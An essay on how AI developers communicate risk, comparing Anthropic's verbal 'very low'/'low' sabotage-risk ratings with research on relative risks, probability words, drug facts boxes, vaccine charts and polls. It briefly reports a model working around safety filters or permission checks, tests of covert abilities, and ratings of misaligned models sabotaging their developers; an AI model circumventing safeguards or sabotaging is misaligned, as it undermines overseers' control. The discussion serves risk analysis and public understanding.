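In October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that some newer contraceptive pills roughly doubled the risk of clots in the legs or lungs. Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues (2007), in *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics*, give the figures behind the warning. About 1 in 7,000 women on the older pills had a clot, compared with about 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones:

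relative risk = (2 ÷ 7,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 7,000) = 2

absolute increase = 2/7,000 − 1/7,000 = 1/7,000, or about 0.014 percentage points

The news reports were about the doubling, and many women stopped taking the pill. Abortions in England and Wales had been falling since 1990 but rose from about 154,000 in 1995 to about 168,000 in 1996. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite an estimate that the scare led to 13,000 extra abortions and about as many extra births. Pregnancy raises the risk of clots more than the newer pills did, so some women who stopped the pill to be safe became pregnant and faced a higher risk of clots.

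The rise in abortions is well documented and its timing fits the scare. Skjeldestad (1997) reported a similar rise in Norway after the news reached women there. But nobody could compare British women who heard the warning with similar women who did not. Abortions also stayed above the 1995 level for years, reaching about 178,000 in 1998, so unless women continued to distrust the pill, there were probably other causes too. The scare very likely caused some of the extra abortions, but 13,000 is a rough estimate of how many.

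It is even harder to say how much of the harm came from the word "doubled", because the committee issued its warning as an emergency and advised many women to change pills. Some might have stopped taking the pill even if every newspaper had printed "2 in 7,000 instead of 1".

Experiments can measure the effect of wording separately from the effect of a real emergency. *Using Alternative Statistical Formats for Presenting Risks and Risk Reductions* (Akl, Oxman and colleagues, 2011) pooled studies that described the same treatment effect to people in relative or absolute terms. People who saw the relative figure thought the effect was larger, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and found it more persuasive, by about 0.7, but did not understand it any better. Most of these studies asked about hypothetical treatments, so they are better evidence of how relative figures affect people's impressions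 than of how they affect what people do.

AI developers use both relative and absolute figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview on LinuxArena, a test of covert abilities. Someone who reads only that comparison cannot tell whether the success rate went from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%.

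An absolute rate can also mislead readers who don't know the total it applies to. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. In a hypothetical total of 50 million responses, that could still be almost 5,000 cases. Readers can't judge whether this is a lot unless the developer gives the number of responses and some idea of how serious the cases were.

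### What people think "unlikely" means

Developers often describe the gravest risks without figures. Climate scientists have faced the same problem, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change officially defined its terms as ranges of probability. In its 2007 report, "very unlikely" meant a probability below 10%, "unlikely" below 33%, "likely" above 66% and "very likely" above 90%.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked volunteers to read sentences from the panel's report and estimate the probability each was meant to convey. Their estimates varied widely and were generally closer to 50% than the official definitions, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Letting volunteers look up the definitions did not solve the problem. Putting the numbers in the sentence,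 as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", worked better.

In 2014, Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and found the same pattern. A 2012 study of Americans by Budescu and two colleagues found that interpretations also depended on people's politics and beliefs about climate change, so readers can interpret a vague word to fit what they already expect.

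The gap between what a word is meant to convey and what people understand can be much wider for small probabilities. European regulators define a "rare" side effect as one that affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. When Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) told patients taking cholesterol drugs that a side effect was rare, the patients estimated their chance of getting it at 18% on average. Patients who saw a number instead estimated about 2%, which was still too high.

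Some readers will find "very low" more reassuring than the company intended, but many may find it more alarming. Reassurance may therefore not be the only reason companies use vague words.

### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

For about a year, Anthropic has rated roughly the same danger, that a misaligned model's actions will contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which was practice for later reports, rated the risk "very low". Anthropic kept that label in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and its *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, then changed it in August.

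| Date | Rating by | Words used |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Bowman and colleagues, on the models of that summer | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, on Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, on Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, on Sonnet 5 | Very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models" |
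| July 2026 | Anthropic, on Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, in its Risk Report | Low |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, on Fable 5.1 | "low rather than very low" |

Anthropic explains fairly clearly what it is rating, which in July was the risk that misaligned actions by its models would substantially enable significantly harmful outcomes. But where it announces the ratings, it doesn't give a probability or range for "very low" or "low", or the period they cover, such as a year.

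According to Anthropic, the risk had already risen in April, but the label stayed the same, so readers who saw only "very low" would have missed the increase. The summary of the Opus 5 card also calls the risk "very low", and only the detailed section adds that it is higher than it was before Mythos Preview. In June, the summary of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 called the risk "low" until Anthropic corrected it to "very low" to match the section inside the card. The company's own editors had mixed up the two labels, so outside readers can hardly be expected to know how much they differ.

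The change in August is harder to interpret because Anthropic attributes it, in the Fable 5.1 card, to greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests, rather than to a more dangerous model. On this account, Anthropic had become less sure about models it had already assessed, and the dates fit. According to The Next Web, the August report covers the period up to 15 July, but Anthropic had rated Opus 5 "very low" as late as 24 July.

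Being less sure can by itself raise an estimate of risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic was 95% confident that the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000, and thought there was a 5% chance that it was really 1 in 100. The average is:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006, or 6 in 10,000

If the incidents reduce its confidence to 80%, the average becomes:

0.80 × 0.0001 + 0.20 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0021, or 21 in 10,000

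The estimated risk is 3.5 times as high, although the models are the same. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) was therefore right in that Anthropic saw a greater risk. But readers could easily take "rising" to mean that the models had begun to behave worse, which Anthropic's explanation of the change does not imply.

Anthropic doesn't always change the label when its confidence falls. Its confidence fell for automated research, but the rating stayed the same. A reader who compares the two ratings can't tell how much doubt it takes to move a risk up a level.

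Verbal ratings cause another problem when Anthropic combines them. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the company splits expected harm into several parts and treats each as a product of factors, most of which it rates in words. For hidden, pervasive misalignment, Anthropic rates the chance that it exists as "very low" and the chance that safeguards fail to prevent a catastrophe as "somewhat low". The post reports finding no rating for the factor in between.

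Suppose two readers accept every word of this. For simplicity, they both assume that a model misaligned in this way would certainly try to cause a catastrophe:

| | "Very low" | "Somewhat low" | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 2% | 30% | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 |
| Reader B | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Reader A thinks a catastrophe is 60 times as likely as reader B does. They might also disagree about whether the resulting probability counts as "low", since even 1 in 167 is a small chance but an enormous risk if the catastrophe would kill millions of people.

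Anthropic could reduce the confusion by giving a numerical range next to each probability word, as in Budescu's experiments. The climate panel's ranges would be far too wide, since a 9% chance of catastrophe would count as "very unlikely". A useful scale would need separate words for 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, over a stated period. The best objection is that nobody has data to support such figures, so they would look more scientific than they are. But a company that thinks "low" could mean anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 can publish that range, which would show readers how uncertain the company is.

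### Does it cost trust to admit uncertainty?

A company may avoid ranges because it fears that people will stop believing it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this worry in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, using five experiments with 5,780 people in total. One experiment ran on the BBC News website. People read facts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India, with or without a statement of uncertainty.

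An unemployment report, for example, might give a single figure of 4%. It could add a range, such as "between 3.8% and 4.2%", or a verbal hedge, such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure, and it could be somewhat higher or lower". Readers noticed the uncertainty with either addition. The verbal hedge slightly reduced their trust in the figure and its source, while the range reduced it little or not at all.

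A range shows people how wrong a figure could be and suggests that somebody has worked it out. If the only wording is "some uncertainty", readers have to guess whether the error is trivial or huge.

Anthropic expresses uncertainty in both numbers and words in the Fable 5.1 card. On its index of general capability, Mythos 5.1 scores 161.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 158.20 to 169.00. The company also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to create a new biological weapon. The public therefore gets a numerical range, the more informative form, for an index few people have heard of but not for biological weapons. There is a good reason for this, because Anthropic can calculate the index from 46 benchmarks but has no similar calculation for the judgement about weapons. Still, van der Bles and colleagues' results suggest that if the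 company has even a rough range in mind, it would lose little trust by publishing it.

The results may not apply fully to catastrophes. The experiments used fairly narrow ranges for things that can be counted, such as unemployment and tigers. If an AI company put the risk of a catastrophe at "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100", people might conclude from such a wide range that the company has no idea what the risk is, and they would be partly right. The participants also didn't read about any danger created by the organisation reporting it.

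### Warning people about chatbots

Research on AI itself has mostly studied the people who use it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether better warnings change how Americans see chatbots as a source of health information. Of their 500 participants, 116 saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes". The other 384 first went through a series of cards, each describing a risk, showing an example conversation and explaining what was wrong with the chatbot's answer. The cards came in four versions, covering either general chatbot risks or risks specific to health, with or without extra cards on how chatbots work, for example that they generate text by probability.

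Everyone then looked at the same five scripted conversations, about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. Afterwards they rated their trust in chatbots for health information and their confidence in deciding when to use them.

| | Usual line only | Risk cards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, 1 to 5 | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence about when to use chatbots, 1 to 5 | 3.97 | 3.85 |

People who saw the cards trusted chatbots less than people who saw only the usual line, by 0.45 standard deviations (d = −0.45). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw only the usual line has about a 62% chance of trusting chatbots more than a randomly chosen person who saw the cards. With no effect, the chance would be 50%. The small difference in confidence could easily be due to chance, and it was the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues had predicted.

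The health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than the general ones, even though both sets used health examples. Explaining how chatbots work made no clear difference. Participants' written comments help explain why they trusted chatbots less but were no surer when to use them. Many said they would be careful and check important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how. Some misread the examples, and one concluded from a card about privacy that an AI could obtain somebody's real medical records. Others dismissed the examples because their own chatbot gave better answers, and one said this was because they paid $20 a month for it.

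The effect also depended on the task. The cards made people less inclined to choose a chatbot over an ordinary web search for medical questions and for help living with a condition. People preferred the chatbot for company when lonely, with or without the cards. A warning about factual errors probably matters less to someone who mainly wants to feel heard.

Participants who knew least about chatbots trusted them most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards brought them closer to better-informed participants, while only the better-informed became more confident. These findings are uncertain because Zhou and colleagues measured knowledge with just two questions and report ten tests of this kind, of which three were significant. With a standard correction for ten tests, the result about knowledge and confidence remains significant (p = 0.001), but the one about knowledge and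 trust does not (p = 0.033).

Such warnings may correct too much trust, as Zhou and colleagues say, but their experiment doesn't prove it because they didn't check whether people then made better decisions. Someone who trusts a chatbot less might check a dangerous answer with a doctor, or might ignore a correct one. The people with cards also spent longer thinking about risks than those who saw a single line, so the extra thinking may have had some effect.

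### Does it matter if AI "thinks"?

Some critics worry less about warnings than about companies saying that a model "thinks" or "decides", which may lead readers to imagine a mind and overestimate what the model can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this with 815 Americans, who answered similar questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

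Some participants read about language models and others about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. Half of each group read articles that described the systems in human-like terms, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the rest read the same content in more mechanical terms, such as "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group of 97 read articles warning of severe dangers from AI, one of which compared its possible power with that of nuclear weapons.

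The human-like wording made little or no difference to people's views on any of the questions, such as who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control, and how far testing can prevent harm. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one explanation predicts the data than another, and found positive evidence that any effect was absent or small. This is more informative than failing to detect an effect, which often means only that the experiment was too small. The articles about danger did change people's views substantially, so a single reading session was long enough to have an effect. People who read those articles also used more human-like language about AI.

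This suggests that what a company reports about a model affects readers more than whether it describes the model in human terms. But the main articles were neutral explanations, and the result might differ for an announcement that a model "tried to escape". Hou and colleagues also excluded people who failed a reading test, and those people may be more like the hurried readers of a real launch post. Even a small effect could add up if people read human-like descriptions of AI every day for years.

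### From using a chatbot to judging a release

Neither experiment asked people whether a company should release a model. Zhou and colleagues studied a choice that users make for themselves, one task at a time. For example, a patient who distrusts a chatbot can look up her symptoms elsewhere. But releasing a model can also affect people who never use AI. If a new model makes cyberattacks easier, a patient may lose access to her hospital's records.

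People can also check a warning about chatbots against their own experience, as the participants did when the examples didn't match the answers they were used to. But almost nobody has experience of a model that helps make a weapon or hides its actions from its developer. People may therefore accept a developer's account of such risks more readily, or they may fall back on their opinion of the company. We can't tell from either experiment which is more likely.

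A fall in trust is also harder to interpret for statements about a release than for chatbots. Zhou and colleagues had reason to think that many people trust chatbots too much, so they could treat lower trust as progress. But nobody knows how much the public ought to trust a rating such as "low", and people who become more worried after reading a statement about a release might be better informed or merely frightened.

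The finding most likely to carry over is that people can learn about a risk without learning what to do about it. Zhou and colleagues point out that a warning about smoking implies an obvious action, quitting, but a warning about a chatbot with thousands of uses does not. Saying that a model poses a "low" risk of catastrophe gives people even less idea of what to do. A hospital's IT manager, for example, can't do anything differently because a rating has gone from "very low" to "low".

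Zhou and colleagues also think that standard advice on risk communication, such as giving absolute figures and frequencies, is hard to apply to chatbots, because people can ask a chatbot anything and nobody can say reliably how often a question leads to harm. When the frequency can't be estimated, they recommend showing people where harm is likely to occur. A developer releasing a system could name the attack it fears, the probable target and what the target could do in advance, even if it had no trustworthy estimate of the chance of an attack.

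Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by showing one group Anthropic's July and September ratings in words and another group the same ratings with numerical ranges, then asking both how likely a catastrophe is and how much the risk has changed. If the first group's answers about the change ranged from "hardly at all" to "ten times", Anthropic would know that its readers had noticed a change but didn't know how big it was.

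## Can risks and benefits be set side by side on one page?

Even if Anthropic printed a numerical range next to each risk rating, readers would still have to look in a separate report for most of the benefits. Putting both on one page would fix that, but people don't seem to judge risks and benefits separately, so what a company tells them about one can change what they believe about the other.

### How news about benefits makes a risk look smaller

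Actual risks and benefits probably tend to rise together, because a very useful technology may be dangerous or safe, but a dangerous and useless one is unlikely to stay legal. Yet *A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found that people who rate an activity as high in risk tend to rate it as low in benefit, and vice versa. This pattern was linked to their overall opinion of the activity.

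People's ratings of AI show the same pattern. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, 1,100 people in Germany each rated 15 statements, from a list of 71, about what AI might do in the next decade. The riskier a statement seemed on average, the less useful it seemed (a correlation of −0.52). This doesn't prove that anyone was confused, since it is sensible to give "AI is misused by criminals" the highest risk rating and medical diagnosis the highest benefit rating, as the participants did.

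A better test is to change people's beliefs about either risks or benefits and see whether their beliefs about the other change too. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, asked 219 American students to rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10 for risk and for benefit. The students then read a short text about each technology and rated the technologies again. Each student's texts dealt only with risks or only with benefits, and described them as either high or low. One text described nuclear power's good safety record and the inspectors at every plant. Among students who read it, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and the average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text made no claim about benefits.

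Individual students were less predictable. The texts moved the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved the opposite way in 45% of cases, did not change in 31% and moved the same way in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain:

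| What the text described | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit down 1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit up 0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk down 0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk down 0.14 |

The original result held up in three of the four cases. In the fourth, people who read that a technology had little benefit believed it but did not conclude that it was riskier.

Finucane and colleagues think people rate both the risks and the benefits of a technology from their general feeling about it, a shortcut they call the affect heuristic. In a smaller study of 54 Australian students, the link between the two ratings was stronger when people had only about five seconds for each answer, which fits this explanation. But Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their own experiment nor the original shows that feelings are the cause. Some people may take "risky" to mean "bad"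 and "beneficial" to mean "good".

A company that writes only about a model's benefits may make the model seem safer without offering any evidence about safety. The effect could also hurt the company, since someone who reads Anthropic's Risk Report but not its Public Benefit Report may underestimate the benefits.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found the same inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit among AI experts as among the public, and perceived risk counted for less in the experts' overall opinion of AI than in the public's. If enthusiasm also affects the people who approve a release, they may underestimate how risky a promising model is.

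None of these experiments tested whether seeing both kinds of information together weakens the effect. It might, because readers given a figure for each do not have to guess one from the other.

### Two columns for a sleeping pill

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and risks in writing, but its reviews are long and badly organised, and the information that patients receive often leaves out how well the drug works. Two Dartmouth doctors, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, designed the drug facts box to fill this gap. It is a one-page table comparing people who took the drug with people who took a placebo. The radio station WMRA (2014) describes the box for the sleeping pill Lunesta. People on the drug fell asleep in 30 minutes, compared with 45 for people on the placebo, and slept 37 minutes longer.

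Schwartz, Woloshin and Gilbert Welch reported two randomised trials of the box in 2009. In each trial, one group saw advertisements with the box, and the other saw them with the usual small-print summary. The first trial showed 231 people advertisements for two heartburn drugs, and the second showed 219 people advertisements for two drugs for preventing heart disease.

| What people got right | With the box | With the usual summary |
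|---|---|---|
| Which heartburn drug works much better | 70% | 8% |
| That the two heartburn drugs have similar side effects | 80% | 38% |
| Which heartburn drug to choose | 68% | 31% |
| How much one heart drug reduces the risk | 72% | 9% |

According to Dartmouth Medicine, 65% of the people without a box overestimated the heart drug's benefit by a factor of ten or more. If a developer publishes no figure for a model's benefits, readers may likewise imagine a much larger benefit than the developer could defend.

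The differences in the table are very large for a change in layout, and the box improved choices as well as knowledge. But people answered by post and could probably consult the box as they wrote, so the trials show that they could read it but not that they would remember it. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (Catlin and Brass, 2018) reviewed research on another standard label, the one on drugs sold without a prescription. It found that the label communicates poorly when readers have to combine several pieces of information, and that it adapts badly to older people and those with low literacy.

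A table with a fixed row for benefits also makes a small benefit harder to hide. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reproduces the box for aducanumab, another Alzheimer's drug. Next to the figures for brain swelling and bleeding, the box shows that the two main trials, taken together, found no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or daily functioning. An AI developer designing its own page could leave the benefits row out.

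### A vaccine with a different answer for each age

By the end of March 2021, the British medicines regulator had received 79 reports of a rare type of blood clot after about 20 million doses of AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine. The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication at Cambridge University drew charts comparing the clots with the intensive-care admissions that the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks. Officials showed them at a press conference on 7 April. Some of the figures, per 100,000 people, were:

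| Age | Level of infection | Intensive-care admissions prevented | Clots caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | Low | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 20–29 | Medium | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 20–29 | High | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| 60–69 | Low | 14.1 | 0.2 |
| 60–69 | High | 127.7 | 0.2 |

For people in their sixties, the vaccine prevented about 70 admissions for every clot, even when infections were low. For people in their twenties, whether the admissions prevented outnumbered the clots depended on how much virus was around. Saying only that "the benefits outweigh the risks" would have been right for the population as a whole but, by this measure, wrong for some young adults. The same day, the government's vaccine advisers recommended that healthy people under 30 get a different vaccine if one was available.

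The charts were clear partly because they left a lot out. They did not count long illnesses, or the people whom a vaccinated person would otherwise have infected, so they understated the benefit. They also compared the vaccine with no vaccine, but many young people in Britain could get a different one after a short wait, so the useful comparison for them was between the two vaccines.

AI developers could likewise give each affected group its own row. A release may be good for a bank that repairs its software within hours and bad for a clinic that takes months, just as the vaccine was better for a 65-year-old than for a 25-year-old.

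### A card for supermarket cameras

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) tested a one-page format for describing an AI system's risks and benefits. The top of the card gives the system's purpose and its risk level under the EU's AI Act. Below that are the benefits, the risks with the safeguards against each, and the data and models the system uses. Tick boxes show which groups get each benefit and which face each risk. The card ends with contact details for reporting problems.

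The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. Each read about two invented supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads number plates in the car park. They got a card for one system and a full report for the other, then wrote an email supporting or opposing each system. Two of the researchers marked the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing whether the writer had read the card or the report.

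| | Email mark, report | Email mark, card | Time, report | Time, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card. Members of the public with the card did better on average than experts with the report. Among the public, 70% preferred the card, compared with 58% in each of the other groups. The report covered the same content at greater length, so the card's advantage probably came from its brevity and layout. Some participants wanted more detail, and one developer suspected that the card left out part of "the big picture".

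Emails earned good marks for being specific, making a clear recommendation and giving varied arguments about matters such as risks, data, benefits and safeguards. The marks did not assess whether the writer had made a good decision. The card uses those same topics as headings, so people may have scored well by going through them in order. The drug trials tested whether people judged the size of a risk correctly, but this experiment did not. Its systems also each had a single purpose, unlike a frontier model.

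### One page for a model with strong cyber skills

A developer could combine the figures from the drug facts box, the separate groups from the vaccine charts and the short descriptions from the card. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a company has built a model that is very good at finding security flaws. The company has three options for the next 12 months. In the baseline, the company doesn't release the new model, but everyone keeps the AI models they already have.

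| | Not released | Vetted defenders only | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious breaches a year | 100 | 85 to 95 | 70 to 140 |
| Change from the baseline | None | 5 to 15 fewer | 30 fewer to 40 more |
| Who gains | Nobody | People whose software the defenders repair | Organisations with staff who can use the model, and some attackers |
| Who is exposed | People already at risk | The same people, and others if access leaks | Mainly small organisations that install repairs slowly |
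| Not counted | Useful work that nobody can do | Delays for honest users without approval | Students' learning, distress after a breach |

If the company gives the model only to vetted defenders, there will be fewer breaches than without the model, even at the pessimistic end of the range. A general release could turn out better or worse than either alternative.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a general release leads to either 70 breaches or 140, and that the company thinks the good outcome has a 64% chance. The expected number is:

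0.64 × 70 + 0.36 × 140 ≈ 95

General release is expected to lead to five fewer breaches than there would be without the model, so the company could say that its benefits outweigh its risks. But that statement would leave out the 36% chance of 40 extra breaches and the middle option's better expected result of about 90 breaches. To prefer general release on these figures, the company would have to be more than 71% confident of the good outcome (70 breaches rather than 140), because 0.71 × 70 + 0.29 × 140 is about 90.

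The totals also conceal who suffers the breaches. Suppose the company's best guesses divide up like this:

| | Large firms | Small organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not released | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Vetted defenders only | 42 | 48 | 90 |
| General release | 20 | 75 | 95 |

General release lowers the total number of breaches but shifts them from large firms to small organisations, where they rise by half. A clinic manager who read only "five fewer breaches" would expect to be slightly safer, even though her risk had gone up a lot.

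Under the tables, the company would announce its decision and what would change it. It might write, "We will give the model to vetted defenders for six months. We will widen access if an outside assessor confirms that software makers have repaired 80% of the serious flaws the model found, and that attackers get past all our safeguards in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. We will withdraw the model if investigators trace more than five serious breaches to it." Conditions like these let the public check later whether the company kept its word. They also give the company a reason to count repairs, the benefit figure that OpenAI did not provide for Astra.

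### Where would the numbers come from?

The strongest criticism of such a page is that nobody knows how many breaches a new model will cause. The range of 70 to 140 would come mostly from expert judgement, and readers might mistake it for a measurement because it is in a table. The company could make this less likely by labelling each figure as a count, a test result or a judgement, and by explaining how confident it is that the actual number will fall within the range. If its experts can't give a narrower range than 20 to 400, the company should print that. Readers would then know that it is releasing a model without knowing whether breaches will fall by four-fifths or quadruple. Giving a range seems to reduce people's trust in a figure only slightly, at least on ordinary subjects such as unemployment.

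Leaving out the numbers would only hide the guesswork. Publishing ranges would at least let outsiders check them against what happened. If a company gave a 90% range for each of ten releases and the true number fell outside the range six times, readers would know to distrust the company's next range.

They still could not check the claim about benefits directly. If 110 breaches follow a general release, there might have been 100 or 130 without it.

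### Catastrophes and benefits without a number

A yearly count works badly for catastrophes. Suppose general release also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that cuts off a country's electricity for weeks. That adds 0.0001 to the expected number of breaches, so the total still rounds to 95 and the table doesn't show the danger. A catastrophe needs its own line, with a range for its probability and an estimate of how many people it could kill.

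It also needs its own limit, like those that OpenAI and Meta already set for severe risks. The one-page comparison would then apply only to options within that limit. If the company could not show that general release met the limit, it would have to rule that option out, even if the expected total were 60 breaches.

Some benefits, such as a student's learning, are hard to count because nobody agrees on a unit. The Lunesta box has a similar problem, since minutes of sleep don't show how rested a person feels. The "not counted" row lets a company describe such benefits in words, but readers may ignore a row without figures, or the company may fill it with promises about curing diseases. The row should list only what this release would add. It should also include harms that are hard to count, such as the distress a patient may feel for years after their records leak.

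### What could an attacker learn?

The totals would not help someone break into a clinic, and attackers already know that small organisations are slow to install repairs. The company would help attackers if it named a product with an unrepaired flaw or described a trick that gets past its safeguards, but readers don't need those details to compare the three options.

Whether to publish the safeguards' failure rate is a harder question. A defender would like to know it, but an attacker who learns that one attempt in 500 succeeds may decide to try 500 times. The company could give the exact rate to an outside assessor and publish only whether it is within the limit of one in 1,000. Readers would then have to rely on the assessor, which is a drawback, but a smaller one than relying on the company alone.

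### When readers accept the same numbers

Two people can believe every figure in the Lunesta box and still disagree about whether falling asleep 15 minutes sooner is worth the side effects. That disagreement is harmless among patients, because each can decide for herself, but a company's decision to release a frontier model applies to everyone.

Values also affect which figures appear. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, list questions to ask about risk controversies, including how far people can separate facts from values and how the definitions of "risk" and "benefit" shape policy before the debate begins. A table of security breaches, for example, favours people who care about security over people who care about their jobs.

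Adding everything up into one score would make the problem worse. In *AI Risk Profiles*, Sherman and Eisenberg (2024) designed a standard document that marks which of nine kinds of risk apply to an AI system and whether its developer has taken steps to reduce each. They warn that counting the risks treats a remote danger and an everyday one as equal, while a weighted score depends on the opinions of whoever chose the weights. They add that a tick for "mitigated" means little unless readers know what the developer is comparing the system with.

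The invented totals contain a weight too, since they count every breach equally. Someone might reasonably think that a breach matters more at a clinic that has to turn patients away than at a large firm with backups. If each breach at a small organisation counts *w* times as much as one at a large firm, the two totals are:

not released: 50 + 50*w*

general release: 20 + 75*w*

General release is better than no release only if *w* is below 1.2. A reader who thinks a breach at a small organisation is 25% worse than one at a large firm should therefore prefer no release, even though general release has the lower total. The company can publish this break-even point, but it can't calculate the right value of *w*, and the large firms and the clinics will probably want different values.

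## Do people trust these statements, and do unclear comparisons cost trust?

Even if a company filled in such a page honestly, few people might believe it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% have a lot.

Pollsters have mostly asked about leaders, companies or AI in general, not about what a company wrote when it released or withheld a model. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a poll question from 13 November, is typical. Such polls show how people feel about AI and its makers, but not whether they believe a particular statement. Someone who dislikes OpenAI's chief executive, for example, may still accept that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests.

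### Four polls in five weeks

Three other national polls came out around the same time as Quinnipiac's: CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026); an AP-NORC poll described by Labow (2026) in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*; and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), a joint poll with the Washington Post and Ipsos. The Pulse of NH, a New Hampshire outlet, reprinted the ABC release under the same title, with details of the method.

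| Poll | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Whether to slow or stop AI development | Americans want to slow it but not stop it |
| Labow, for AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September, adults nationwide | What AI companies should do, with four options | 47% slow down, 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety |
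| ABC News | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | AI's effect on society | 57% bad, 42% good |

The margin of error is 2.9 points for the AP-NORC poll and 2 points for the ABC poll, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either majority.

The wording of a question can matter far more than sampling error. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. About two weeks later, only 33% told ABC News that there was a high risk of human extinction from AI. In an earlier Morning Consult survey, from May, just 20% agreed that AI companies' products posed a real risk of ending human civilisation (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). Opinion may have changed since May, but people can also be concerned about a danger without rating the risk as high. A company or a critic could quote whichever of the three figures suited them.

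Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% think AI does more harm than good, 9% think it does more good than harm, and 52% chose "equal amounts". Without that middle answer, many of the 52% would have had to choose a side or give no opinion.

Many people also distrust individual tech executives. In August, Euronews (2026) reported that distrust ranged from 65% of respondents for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir. About 75% distrusted Dario Amodei, roughly the same share as distrusted Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company, so Amodei's warnings about AI had not given him an obvious advantage. The figures appear to come from a CNBC poll that covered only people aged 18 to 34, described in TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026).

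### Good for me, bad for society

People are more positive about AI's effect on them personally than about its effect on society. In the ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad, but only 42% thought it was good for society. So at least 8% of adults (50 − 42) think AI is good for them but not for society.

People can find AI useful and also fear it without contradicting themselves. A hospital's IT manager may save an hour a day by using a chatbot to write reports, and also fear that somebody will use a stronger model to attack the hospital. She sees the saved hour herself, while the attack has not happened and would mostly hurt other people. In the ABC poll, 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of many jobs being lost.

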